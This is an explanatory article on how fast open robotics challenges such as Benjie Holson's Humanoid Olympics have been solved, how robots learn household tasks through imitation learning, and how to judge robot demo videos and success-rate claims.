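# How quickly open robotics challenges are solved, and how to forecast robot capability from them

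## What robotics challenges are and how robots learn to meet them

Roboticists track progress in their field partly by publishing tasks that robots cannot yet do. An open challenge is a task published with stated rules that no robot is known to have met. For example, in September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published a well-known set of household chores called the Humanoid Olympics. A challenge's time to solution is the time between its publication and the first accepted solution. A collection of these times is evidence about how fast robots are improving.

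When someone poses a hard robotics task, a company typically releases a demo (a public showing of a robot doing a task, usually a video) some months later, and forecasters have to judge what it implies for the next task. A video of a robot folding a towel could show a machine that can handle most household cloth, or one that the company spent a few days preparing for one towel on one table. In the second case, the next task will need its own preparation, and the same method may not work on it at all. To tell these cases apart, a forecaster has to know what kind of test the robot passed and how it came to pass it.

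### Three kinds of test

Holson's list is a one-off challenge, in which a task counts as solved after the first accepted success. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*, Holson describes the list as part challenge and part prediction, because he looked for things that robots could not do but that he expected someone to manage soon. A test like this shows when a task was first done but very little about dependability, because unless the rules require more, a robot that fails nineteen times and succeeds on the twentieth has still solved the task.

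Competitions recur, and one that keeps its rules from year to year produces a series of winning results. Entrants compete under the same rules at the same time, which makes the ranking fairer than any comparison of company videos. Growth in entries makes the results harder to compare across years, though. The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing grew from about 500 robots in 25 events in 2025 to more than 2,000 robots in 50 events in 2026, according to Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics at QUT in Australia. With four times as many robots, the best one would probably be better even if the typical robot had not improved. Other contests are much narrower, such as the LeHome Challenge, part of the 2026 robotics conference ICRA, in which teams had to make a cheap two-armed robot fold tops, trousers and shorts, first in simulation and then on a real machine. The robot had to work from three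 camera views without being told which garment was in front of it, according to *Learning to Fold* (2026), one entrant's account.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which researchers compare many systems. It stays open after a success, and each new model adds a score. Most robot benchmarks run in simulation because laboratories share no standard robot, as the Toyota Research Institute (2025) points out in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Real trials are also expensive because someone has to own the hardware and reset the scene after each attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that tests of language models avoid these costs. On RoboArena, a community-run service, volunteers compare two models at a time, and the results give each model an Elo rating, as in chess.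 The essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* recommends this tournament style because it ranks models with relatively few trials. Elo ratings only compare models with each other, so the top model can still fail at most of what people ask it to do.

### Moravec's paradox

How easy a challenge is for a person is a poor guide to which one robots will meet next. Robots at the Beijing games can now outrun people, but no robot system can reliably do the laundry from basket to folded pile, as interest.co.nz observed after the same games. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that computers reach adult level at checkers or intelligence tests much more easily than they reach a one-year-old's level at seeing and moving, an observation now called Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence, a company that builds models for controlling robots, offers an explanation in *Moravec's Paradox and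 the Robot Olympics* (2025). Evolution tuned human brains for handling objects, so people hardly notice that it is difficult, and they cannot put the skill into words. A violinist's instructions barely get a beginner started, and nobody posts directions on the web for how to move an arm to clean a greasy pan. Programmers therefore have no rules to write down, and a language model trained on web text has nothing to learn the skill from. If this explanation is right, the paradox is mostly due to missing data and should weaken for any skill for which someone collects the data.

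Folding towels is an old example of this. Around 2008, Pieter Abbeel, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, set out to teach a robot to fold laundry. His team spent months just studying laundry baskets, according to WAMC's *Robots Are Really Bad At Folding Towels* (2015). A robot has trouble seeing where one item stops and the next begins. Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* stresses that fabric also crumples and creases unpredictably. Abbeel told NPR (2015) that the hardest things to get a robot to do are the ones children learn by about age ten.

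### How a robot learns to fold a towel

Most laboratories now teach robots from recorded examples instead of written rules. A person controls the robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation, and steers its arms through a whole job, such as folding a towel. The person repeats the job hundreds of times, by Holson's account, and each run is recorded as one example. The equipment can be fairly cheap. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-armed system that was built for under $20,000 and learned fiddly jobs such as slotting in a battery, with 80–90% success from ten minutes of recordings.

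During each run a computer logs the camera images, the angle of every joint and the movement that the operator commands. At 50 commands a second, a fold that takes one minute leaves 3,000 pairs, each matching a view of the towel with what the person did next. Engineers then train a neural network on the pairs. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, write the aim of the training like this:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_{\theta}\left(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t},\, C_t\right)\right]$$

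Here $o_{t-T:t}$ denotes the recent camera images and joint angles, $C_t$ the instruction (such as "fold the towel"), and $a_{t:t+H}$ the next short run of movements. The network $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability to every possible run of movements, and training adjusts its weights $\theta$ so that the movements the person made become as probable as possible, on average over all the recordings. Researchers call this imitation learning, or behaviour cloning.

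The probabilities matter because people do not fold a towel the same way every time. If half the recordings start from the left edge and half from the right, a network that produced the average movement would send the gripper to the middle, where there is nothing useful to hold. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with a technique also used to generate images. The network starts from random noise and refines it, in ten steps, into one plausible sequence of 50 movements. On the faster robots, this sequence lasts one second. The robot carries out the first 25 movements, then takes new images and generates another sequence.

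Imitation suits towels in large part because the engineers need no equations for how terry cloth sags, only enough recordings of someone handling it. The Toyota team lists soft, transparent and reflective objects, along with two-handed jobs, among the things that behaviour cloning handles well and that were hard for older methods. Operators are also easy to find, since nearly anyone can fold a towel, and a botched fold does no damage, so the robot can shake the towel out and try again. Imitation should do worst on jobs that a person at the controls cannot do, because there is then no demonstration to record.

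Its well-known weakness, even with towels, is that small errors compound. Suppose the gripper closes two centimetres from the corner. The towel now hangs in a shape that few of the recordings contain, so the network's next movement is less likely to be right, and the towel ends up in a shape even less like the recorded ones. Zhao and colleagues designed their network to output whole sequences of movements partly to limit this problem. It has persisted through several generations of models. *Training in Deployment* (2026) describes robots that still drift into situations their training data doesn't cover, and precise steps that can remain hard to improve even after many more teleoperated runs.

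Most groups now tackle hard household tasks by adapting a robot foundation model, a neural network already trained on broad robot and other data. The most common design is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. A current example is Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind says can run anything from a tabletop arm to a full humanoid (The Decoder, *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*, 2026). Rivière and Denain (2026) also list models built on video generators and models that companies pretrain in simulation in *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research institute Epoch AI. They find that every leading company working on the hardest tasks starts from a pretrained model of some kind.

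The *π0* model shows how the layers fit together. Black and colleagues took an existing model with 3 billion parameters, trained on images and text from the web, and added a smaller network of 300 million parameters to produce movements. They trained the combination on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. The part they collected themselves covered 68 tasks on seven types of robot. They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on examples of one task, using about five hours of recordings for the simplest tasks and 100 or more for the hardest. The web data contributes general knowledge. Holson's example is roughly what a teapot is and that people put water in it. The broad robot data contributes examples of recovering from mistakes, which a model trained only on careful recordings of good folds would lack because those recordings contain hardly any mistakes.

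The best evidence that pretraining helps comes from the Toyota team, because the people scoring its 1,800 real-world trials did not know which model was running the robot. In simulation, a pretrained model needed less than 30% of the task-specific recordings to match a network trained from scratch. On one real task, setting a breakfast table, it did better with 15% of the recordings than the other network did with all of them. Without fine-tuning, the pretrained model lost this advantage, doing about as well as the single-task networks in simulation and worse than them on real robots under ordinary conditions. The fine-tuned model also failed oddly when asked to turn a cup upside down in simulation, leaving the robot in its starting position in 89 of 200 runs.

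Pretraining also changes what makes a task difficult. Black and colleagues graded their new tasks by how much they differed from the pretraining data. They rated towel folding as easy because the data already contained shirt folding, and changing a roll of paper towels as hard because the data contained nothing like it. A person who saw any difference in difficulty would grade the two the other way round. Similarity to the pretraining data is a more useful measure for a forecaster than human effort, but companies seldom publish enough about their data for outsiders to apply it.

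Training methods are still changing, and some now rely less on teleoperated recordings. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes a model pretrained only on first-person video of people, 50,000 hours in total. Robot recordings are added only afterwards, with 50 per task on the real robot. Ai and colleagues focused on the fine-tuning step. They labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. This let them train on clumsy and failed runs without teaching the robot to be clumsy, because the prompt can ask for a fast, high-quality run without mistakes at run time. Their model folds laundry and works an espresso machine with no task-specific training. If that becomes normal, a new demo will be better evidence about the next task than it was when each demo needed its own set of recordings.

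### Success rate, task progress and transfer

The usual measure of a trained robot is its success rate, the share of trials in which it completes the whole task. Task progress gives partial credit by measuring the share of steps the robot completes in a trial. Black and colleagues score towel folding out of three: one point for the first half-fold, one for the second and one for neatness. Suppose a robot gets ten tries. In five it earns every point, in three it makes both folds but leaves the towel untidy, and in two it never grasps the towel. Its success rate is 50% and its task progress is 21 points out of 30, or 70%. A robot that made both folds every time but never left the towel neat would have a task progress of 67% and a success rate of zero. The success rate is the better measure for someone who needs the whole task done. Task progress is more informative when a task is so hard that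 nearly every trial fails, because it distinguishes a robot that almost finishes from one that does nothing. Task progress is also a little more open to dispute. When a second group of Toyota reviewers rechecked a sample of trials, they disagreed with about 2% of the verdicts on success and about 6% of the answers on individual steps.

Both figures depend on the set-up. The Toyota team says it can raise or lower success rates by changing how widely the starting positions vary or the number of recordings, and it aimed for rates near 50% because differences between models show up best there. More trials also make the estimate more precise. Five successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 77%. With 50 trials, the number Toyota ran per real task, 25 successes narrow the range to roughly 37% to 63%.

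Transfer is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. It is assessed by measuring the other two scores first with the familiar towel and then with an unfamiliar one in somebody else's kitchen. Rivière and Denain found that most demos show a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and they advise against assuming transfer that nobody has shown. Laundry is one of their few exceptions, since a Physical Intelligence model had folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home new to it. Ai and colleagues report a rarer kind of transfer, to a different robot body. Their model folded a t-shirt on a type of robot for which the training data contained no laundry folding, about as well as expert operators did when they first tried it by teleoperation. Holson, who has visited Physical Intelligence, told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different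 sock might still make a skill fail, and that each step towards generality seems to take about ten times as much data, which turns days of recording into weeks or months.

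## The Humanoid Olympics: what was predicted and what happened

Holson wrote his list of chores because the World Humanoid Robot Games had disappointed him. Robot kickboxing is fun to watch, but he thought people mostly want a robot that does housework. He also worried that they were concluding too much from videos of robots folding laundry. As Holson argued in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, folding suits today's methods unusually well, so it is weak evidence about other chores. He chose tasks that he thought would need something those methods lacked. The list was therefore a forecast of how soon robots would do the tasks and what roboticists would have to invent first. He was too pessimistic about the timing and mostly wrong about which inventions would be needed.

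### The forecast

Holson had in mind imitation learning from teleoperated recordings, each 10 to 30 seconds long, and he saw four limits to this method. The operator cannot feel how hard the robot's wrists are pushing, so the recordings contain little skilful use of force for a network to learn. Operators also struggle to do much with a robot's fingers beyond opening and closing the hand. Robot hands have almost no sense of touch. Judging from videos, Holson guessed that the robots were accurate to only 1–3 cm. A robot can handle a towel despite these limits, because a pinch is enough to lift it and a camera can show whether the grasp worked.

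The new tasks were meant to be less forgiving. Spraying a window requires a finger that can move independently and is strong enough to pull the trigger. To make a peanut butter sandwich, a robot has to pick up a knife and then shift its grip until it can scoop and spread. In the key task, someone drops a ring with at least two keys into the robot's hand, and the robot must put the right one into a lock and turn it without putting the ring down. To open a door, the robot must grasp and twist the handle hard, then pull along an arc, because its hand tends to slip off if it pulls in any other direction. A self-closing pull door also swings back as the robot walks through, so the robot has to block it with another limb or move quickly. The last event consists of wet jobs, which a useful cleaning robot must handle even though robots usually have to stay dry.

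Entrants had to send an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could have wheels, but machines built for a single task, such as factory orange peelers, were not allowed. It could take up to ten times as long as Holson had taken in his own videos of the chores. The first robot to succeed won the medal, and Holson would also accept later challengers if they were at least 25% faster than the current winner. He judged the entries himself and reserved the right to be arbitrary about the spirit of the challenge. He left the question of whether arms bolted to a table should count to a poll of his readers.

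Holson originally gave written time estimates for only two of the fifteen tasks. He expected someone to claim the medal for the round-knob door by December 2025, and he put the dress shirt 3–10 years away. He later described a fuller schedule to Scientific American, with some bronze tasks done in the first month or two, silver and gold in the next six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. That schedule doesn't quite match his written estimate that the shirt would take at least three years. The written estimates are the safer record because he made them before he knew the results.

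| Event | Task | Holson's expected date | First accepted solver | Departure from the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Bronze: enter a round-knob push door | By December 2025 | IHMC, 16 October 2025 | – |
| Doors | Silver: enter a self-closing push door with a lever handle | – | None | – |
| Doors | Gold: enter a self-closing pull door with a lever handle | – | Physical Intelligence, 22 December 2025 | – |
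| Laundry | Bronze: fold an inside-out T-shirt | – | Physical Intelligence, 22 December 2025 | – |
| Laundry | Silver: turn a sock inside-out | – | Physical Intelligence, 22 December 2025 | – |
| Laundry | Gold: hang a men's dress shirt, with one sleeve inside-out at the start | 3–10 years | None | – |
| Tools | Bronze: clean a window with spray and paper towels | – | Physical Intelligence, 22 December 2025 | – |
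| Tools | Silver: make a peanut butter sandwich | – | Physical Intelligence, 22 December 2025 | – |
| Tools | Gold: use a key | – | Physical Intelligence, 22 December 2025 | The robot picked the key up off a table |
| Fingertips | Bronze: roll matched socks | – | Sunday Robotics, by January 2026 | – |
| Fingertips | Silver: use a dog-poop bag | – | Physical Intelligence, 22 December 2025 | – |
| Fingertips | Gold: peel an orange | – | None (RobotEra claimed it in April 2026) | Physical Intelligence used a metal tool, so its attempt does not count |
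| Wet jobs | Bronze: wet a sponge and wipe a counter | – | Physical Intelligence, 22 December 2025 | – |
| Wet jobs | Silver: clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand | – | Physical Intelligence, 22 December 2025 | – |
| Wet jobs | Gold: wash a greasy pan with a sponge | – | Physical Intelligence, 22 December 2025 | – |

Physical Intelligence also used a fixed robot for some tasks. Whether this broke the rules depends on the result of the poll. The company doubts that wheels would have made those tasks harder.

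### Doors and socks

IHMC, a robotics institute in Florida, won the first medal when its robot went through a push door with a round knob in 18 seconds. Holson added the result to his post on 16 October 2025, well ahead of his December date.

This medal is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. Holson had suspected from the start that somebody might already have done the task without his noticing, and IHMC had at least come close. *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (2024) describes six kinds of door that IHMC's Nadia humanoid could get through, including doors with knobs, push bars and levers. Push doors took Nadia less than 20 seconds. Pull doors took about ten seconds longer, because the robot had to stop further back, keep clear of the door and open it fully before walking through. The set-up was a little artificial. Nadia trailed a tether to a hydraulic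 pump, and the doors had real handles and hinges but no top to the frame, because the robot could not be allowed to fall. Still, the few weeks between Holson's post and the medal probably reflect how long IHMC took to enter more than how long the problem took to solve.

IHMC also won its medal with a different method from the one Holson had described. *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (Calvert, 2026) describes the history of the institute's software, which engineers developed over about a decade. They build a behaviour out of footsteps and arm movements, define the movements relative to objects such as the door panel, and can edit the result while the system is running. The medal run presumably used some version of this software, in which case it relied little on imitation learning. Calvert also times a run from 9 March 2026 in which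 IHMC's newer robot, Alex, went through a push door with a lever handle. If that door had a self-closing spring, the run would be relevant to the silver task that nobody has claimed.

Sunday Robotics, a start-up that wants to put robots in homes, won the bronze for rolling matched socks. The model in Sunday's *ACT-1*, announced in November 2025, also departed from the usual training method by learning without any teleoperated examples.

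### Physical Intelligence's entry

On 22 December 2025, about three and a half months after Holson's post, Physical Intelligence published videos of eleven tasks. Ten were done more or less to the rules and accepted as solutions, and one broke the rules. The company's researchers had fine-tuned their latest model, which builds on the earlier π0.6, using less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks. They describe this as a side project and say that most of the work was collecting the data. The sock task took about eight hours of recordings, or 176 successful examples according to the newsletter Understanding AI (2026).

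The average success rate was 52% and the average task progress was 72%. If a success counts as full progress and each task had the same number of trials, the failed runs got about 42% of the way through their tasks on average. According to Understanding AI, the robot took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of the tasks. A 52% success rate is enough for a contest that one good video can win, but it would be unacceptable in a kitchen. The company did not try to maximize the success rate, and it left out the reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that it uses elsewhere to make robots faster and more reliable.

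For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model, which had learned from images and text but had no broad training on robots. It never completed a task, and its average task progress was 9%. This model is fairly close to what Holson had described in September, a network that learns one activity from recordings of that activity. So he may have been roughly right about that method, and wrong because a different one was already available. The gap between the two models' success rates, 52% and zero, is much larger than any in the Toyota team's tests, where a network trained from scratch could often catch up if it got several times as many recordings. Physical Intelligence's tasks were longer and messier, which could explain the difference. The ordinary model might also have started to succeed with fifty hours of recordings instead of nine.

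The researchers disagreed with some of Holson's medals. They found the sandwich (silver) harder than the key (gold), because the robot has to scoop and spread with delicate force and then finish the sandwich neatly. They also called the poop bag extremely hard, since the robot must separate the edges of the bag and get it over the gripper. Holson is an experienced roboticist who had thought about each task and filmed himself doing it, yet his ranking was still partly wrong. Estimates of difficulty based only on a task's description are likely to be less accurate than his.

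### Ten, eleven or twelve

Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with solving 11 of the 15 tasks, while Understanding AI credits it with 10. The counts differ on whether to include peeling an orange. The robot's gripper could not do this unaided, so the researchers gave it a metal tool. The rules forbid such tools, and the researchers left the attempt out of their own count, so the correct count for the company is 10. IHMC solved a door task and Sunday solved a sock task, which brings the total for the whole field to 12.

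The count of twelve is slightly generous, because no robot has yet shown on the key task the skill Holson wanted to test, which is moving an object around within one hand. Physical Intelligence's robot picked the key up from a table and used its grippers to turn it round. It seems sensible that Holson awarded the medal but left a stricter version open, in which the key drops into one hand and the robot has to get it into the lock without using the other. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* lists this version as still unclaimed in January 2026, along with the self-closing push door, the dress shirt and the orange.

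The push door is still unclaimed, even though Holson ranked it as easier than the pull door, which a robot has already done. Most likely nobody with a suitable robot has bothered to enter.

The orange-peeling task may have been solved since then. Machine Heart's *How a Chinese Company Swept the Embodied Intelligence Olympics* credits RobotEra, a Chinese company also translated as Star Motion Era, with results on three of the tasks. Its robot peeled an orange without a tool in 1 minute 47 seconds, while Physical Intelligence's robot took 2 minutes 46 seconds with one. RobotEra's robot also used a key in 49 seconds, compared with 66 for Physical Intelligence's, and turned a sock inside-out in 64 seconds after training on 120 examples, about a third fewer than Physical Intelligence had needed. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) dates the announcement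 to 10 April 2026.

All three times beat the earlier ones by at least 25%, though the key only barely did, so RobotEra was probably trying to meet Holson's rule for challengers. The Humanoid Olympics is a list on a blog with a single judge, although both outlets write as if the company had won a tournament. Holson is not known to have accepted any of the three entries. The reports also omit how often the robot succeeded and whether the key started in its hand. For now, the orange task is best treated as claimed but unconfirmed. If Holson accepts it, the time to solution will be about seven months, which is within the schedule he remembers having in mind for the gold tasks.

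### Which assumptions failed

Holson has been frank about his wrong predictions. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* reprints an unattributed passage that is evidently his, since the writer mentions having selected the tasks. He had believed that spreading peanut butter and wiping glass needed force feedback, that keys and socks needed many-fingered hands, and that a robot could clean its own gripper only if it was built to get wet. Physical Intelligence did all of these tasks with cameras and simple pincers.

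He has changed his mind most about force. In September 2025 he thought the lack of force information limited what robots could learn. Then he visited Physical Intelligence and found out that its robots have no force sensors. He later told Scientific American that the cameras provide this information indirectly. A wrist camera sits close enough to the fingers to show the rubber on them deflecting and the object giving way. When the robot spreads peanut butter, the knife visibly dips and squashes the bread. If he is right, robots do need force information, but it doesn't have to come from a force sensor, as he had assumed. The explanation is plausible but untested. A simple check would be to cover the wrist cameras and run the tasks again. None of the tasks that robots have done so far needs the hand to work where a camera can't see, so these results don't show that touch never matters.

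Holson's own career had given him evidence against the assumption about fingers. In a footnote to the first list, he recalled a robot he had worked on in 2008 that had one big two-fingered gripper and one elaborate hand with 22 separate joint movements, which was very hard to control. He ended up using the gripper for most of the teleoperated tasks. Imitation learning depends on recordings of an operator controlling the robot, and those recordings are better with a simple gripper the operator can control well than with a complex hand the operator can't.

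He also doubted the precision limit. In another footnote, he attributed it mainly to teleoperation rather than to the trained models, and pointed to videos from the company Generalist of tasks that need accuracy finer than a centimetre. Zhao and colleagues' low-cost arms had been slotting batteries into place since 2023, which is the same kind of task as putting a key in a lock.

Some of his reasoning held up. He had written that the dress shirt would take a long time partly because someone would need to make a strong, dexterous hand small enough to fit inside a sleeve. Physical Intelligence skipped the shirt because its gripper is too wide, and said its next hardware should fix this. The same gripper also failed on the orange. The shape of the robot's hand was therefore the obstacle in both gold tasks the company missed, and more recordings would not have helped. When forecasting a new task,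 it helps to check early whether existing hands can physically do it, since this is often easier to answer than whether a network can learn it.

Holson and Physical Intelligence also explain the success differently. Holson told Scientific American that apparently you just add more recorded examples and it works. Physical Intelligence gives most of the credit to pretraining, the broad robot training that came before the examples, and its baseline result supports that view. The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the number of examples matters most, each new task should take about as much work as the last. If pretraining matters more, a better pretrained model could make many tasks feasible at once, and they would be solved in clusters. The ten solutions of 22 December look like such a cluster. They also suggest that several of the tasks were already feasible in September, but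 nobody had spent the day or two needed to record examples for each one.

### The second round

Holson published a harder set in January 2026, again with five events and fifteen tasks. He judged that robots had done nearly all of the first set about 15 months early.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eggs | Catch an egg thrown from at least 3 feet | Fry an egg sunny-side up and plate it | Separate the yolk using the shell |
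| Tools | Clean up a large ketchup spill, leaving no residue | Hammer a nail flush with the wood | Wind and throw a yo-yo |
| Bedroom | Make a bed | Put on a fitted sheet | Put on a duvet cover |
| Fingertips | Open a granola bar | Turn to page 67 of a paperback while holding it | Deal, sort and lay down a poker hand |
| Full body | Carry a coffee table through a door with a person | Take out the trash | Get into a car and buckle up |

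Catching an egg, swinging a hammer and throwing a yo-yo all require fast, well-timed movement, which nothing in the first round tested. The robot can't take ten times as long over the critical movement, as the first-round winners did. Making a bed requires long reach and a fair amount of strength, and the robot has to walk or roll around the bed while handling the sheets. Carrying the coffee table adds a human partner, who walks forwards while the robot deals with the door. Some tasks are awkward even for people. Holson says he slides a fried egg onto a plate intact about two times in three.

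The ketchup task requires the counter to be spotless at the end, because commenters had complained that the robots in the earlier cleaning videos waved a sponge about without getting much clean. Videos still have to be uncut, but Holson now lets companies speed them up because he had given up on getting them to post footage at normal speed. The ten-times allowance still applies, so a judge now has to work out the true speed. Holson also gave no expected dates this time. He wrote that the paperback task might not be crazy difficult, but that he trusted his guesses less than he used to.

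In early September 2026, more than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of the fifteen. No claim appears to have followed by early December, although a company could film its robot doing one of the tasks, such as opening a granola bar, without mentioning Holson. As some separate evidence on the nail task, Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) notes that humanoids struggled to hammer nails at the Beijing games that August.

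The slow start is partly due to the difficulty of the tasks. Robots that work at a quarter to a tenth of human pace are poorly suited to tasks that depend on speed, and long tasks strain their memory. Holson allows 46 minutes for the duvet cover, which implies that he took about four and a half minutes himself. At the pace of Physical Intelligence's first-round entry, a robot would need between 18 and 46 minutes. The company's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes of what it has done, according to Understanding AI. That limit might not stop a robot from finishing the duvet cover, since it can see its progress by looking at the bed, but it leaves little margin if something goes wrong halfway.

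A challenge also needs entrants. Without Physical Intelligence, only two of the fifteen first-round tasks would have been solved by the end of 2025, and people would have cited that as proof that progress in robotics had stalled. The company has not published a second-round entry. Outsiders can't tell whether it tried the tasks and failed or had other priorities.

Some claims from 2026 make the lack of entries harder to explain by cost alone. Generalist announced in August that its latest model could complete a new task from one human example, and Skild AI said soon afterwards that its S1 model could do the same from a single video, for tasks up to ten minutes long. If one example were enough for the granola bar or the paperback, somebody could attempt most of Holson's list in a week. Both announcements came shortly before Understanding AI's report, so companies had hardly had time to try.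 Another year without solutions would suggest that learning from one example works mainly for tasks similar to those in the models' training data.

### Holson's estimate for home robots

The first round also led Holson to shorten his estimate of how long it will be before people have robots at home, from at least 15 years to at least six. Both figures are lower bounds, so the new one doesn't rule out 15 years. The nine-year revision is still surprisingly large, given that the tasks were solved only about 15 months early by his count.

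He explains that he had expected a long wait before a robot could do anything useful in a human space, even as a demo, and that this wait is now mostly over. He has not become more optimistic about the next stage. He compares it to Waymo, whose cars were driving on public roads in 2009, though he could not pay for a ride in one until 2024. He sees reliability and safety as the main obstacles for home robots. He would like wheeled robots with arms to come first, because a humanoid falls over when it loses power.

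Sunday has since reported that its newer model, ACT-2, folds laundry with 99.1% success in a range of places it has not seen before, without extra training for each one. A robot that copes this well with unfamiliar tables and lighting has overcome much of the reliability problem that Holson described as the bottleneck, at least for laundry. Robotics companies have worked on laundry longer than on any other household job. Testing the robot on the fitted sheet and the duvet cover would show how far the same approach extends to larger cloth items.

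## How to check that a robot has solved a task

Holson decided each medal by watching a video. A forecaster usually has less evidence, perhaps a short clip, a caption and a percentage, and has to work out what it supports. It makes sense to start with the easiest checks, because a clip that fails one of them doesn't need the rest.

### Autonomy, cuts and playback speed

The robot in a video may be fake, or it may be real but steered by a person. In June 2026 a small software company called Qualia posted a video of a humanoid washing dishes, and its founder then admitted that the humanoid wasn't real, according to Futurism's *Google DeepMind Partner Admits Its Video of a Humanoid Robot Is Fake*. Quartz reported that Elon Musk posted a video of Tesla's Optimus humanoid in which a person just off-screen was controlling the robot. Years before Optimus, the robotics site Hizook complained about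 a video of Stanford's PR1 robot that was teleoperated throughout and apparently sped up many times over.

Jeremy Hsu's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (Ars Technica, 2026) quotes Dipam Patel, a doctoral candidate at Purdue University, who recommends assuming that someone is operating the robot remotely unless the company or paper explicitly says otherwise. This is a sensible default, since a company whose robot works alone has every reason to say so. Many videos include no such statement. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers in October and found a clear statement of autonomy on three, all from Figure. One had a partial label, five had none and one wasn't checked. The sample is tiny, and a label only records what the company claims.

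Viewers also look for signs of teleoperation in the footage, with mixed results. At a Tesla event in Miami in December 2025, an Optimus robot raised its hands to its face and fell over backwards, and people online guessed that its operator had just taken off a headset. BGR's *Tesla Optimus Robot's Public Failure Has To Be Seen To Be Believed* notes that Tesla had not commented but had used hidden operators at an event in October 2024. That earlier event is better evidence of teleoperation than the gesture. Partial human help is harder to spot. Rivière and Denain report that Loki Robotics, which runs cleaning robots in offices and on campuses, acknowledges that many unusual situations needed teleoperation. Even when the normal run is autonomous, it helps to ask who dealt with the exceptions.

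A teleoperated demo is useful because it shows that the robot's arms and hands are physically capable of the task, but it does harm when people mistake it for an autonomous one. IEEE Spectrum points out that people who make this mistake will undervalue the first robot that does the task alone. A forecaster who makes it will record too short a time to solution.

Cuts can hide failed attempts and moments when someone put a towel back within the robot's reach. Rivière and Denain single out an hour-long uncut video of Figure's robot sorting packages because most robot demos are short and heavily edited. Playback speed can be just as misleading. They found bedroom-tidying videos played at up to ten times normal speed. Skild AI's video of a robot putting earphones into their case varied so much in speed that they could only estimate how slow the robot was. Without a speed label, falling cloth,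 running water or a person walking past gives a rough idea of the true speed.

### Whether the robot did the task as posed

The simplest check is to compare a video's first and last frames with the written rule, because much of a task's difficulty is in how it starts and ends. In Holson's rules, the T-shirt starts inside out in a wad and must end up right side out and tolerably folded. The peanut butter jar must be closed at the start and the end, and the paper towels must still be on the roll. A sandwich video that opens with the lid already off has skipped an awkward two-handed twist.

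Holson once programmed a robot to get through a self-closing pull door, which is his gold door task, but he ruled it out because the robot took over four minutes and needed a special doorstop. Physical Intelligence volunteered its own departures from the rules, including the metal tool it used on the orange. Other entrants may disclose less, and a doorstop is easy to miss in a video.

Competition results also need careful checking. At the 2026 Beijing games a humanoid ran 400 metres in 39.7 seconds, faster than the human record of 43.03. But Humanoid.guide's *Humanoids beat human sprint records at Beijing robot games* adds that the sprinting robots couldn't brake and ran into a thick mat beyond the finish line. Only a little over 40% of the events required full autonomy, so a medal doesn't show that a robot worked alone unless its event required it.

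### How many trials, and who picked them

One accepted video shows only that success is possible. If a robot completes a task 5% of the time and its engineers film 50 attempts, they have a 92% chance of recording at least one success. That video could look exactly like one from a robot that succeeds 95% of the time. Physical Intelligence's average success rate of 52% in the first Humanoid Olympics was known only because the company published it.

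Ten successes in ten trials are better evidence, but still weaker than they sound. The usual method is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which the Toyota team also uses on the project page for its study. When every trial succeeds, the top of the interval is 100%. The bottom is the success rate at which such a perfect run would have only a 2.5% chance of happening:

$$p_{\text{low}}^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p_{\text{low}} = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$$

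So ten successes in ten trials are still barely consistent with a robot that fails almost a third of the time. Longer perfect runs narrow the range of plausible failure rates slowly.

| Trials, all successful | Lowest success rate in the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 69% |
| 50 | 93% |
| 100 | 96% |
| 300 | 98.8% |

Supporting a claim of 99% reliability takes about 300 trials without a failure. A robot that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding 299 times in a row, so a streak that long is decent evidence that the true rate is at least 99%. This is a one-sided test. The two-sided interval in the table is a little stricter and requires 368 trials without a failure. If the robot fails once, the one-sided test requires 473 trials in total.

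These calculations assume that the engineers report every trial. If they choose which to report, the interval means very little. A robot with an 80% success rate will succeed in every trial of a ten-trial session about 11% of the time, so a team that films ten sessions has a 68% chance of at least one perfect session to post. The reported interval would start at 69%, which looks respectable, but the team would have got it by picking its best session.

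To prevent this, Chen, Kimble and colleagues (2026) propose in *ManipulationNet* to send every laboratory the same objects and limit how many attempts it gets in a given period. A server registers each trial as soon as the laboratory starts the software, so a team can't drop a bad one unnoticed. The server also issues a one-time code that must appear on camera, which rules out old footage. During the run, the software sends digital fingerprints of randomly chosen frames, which won't match the video if anyone edits it later. Human judges then score all the entries by the same standard.

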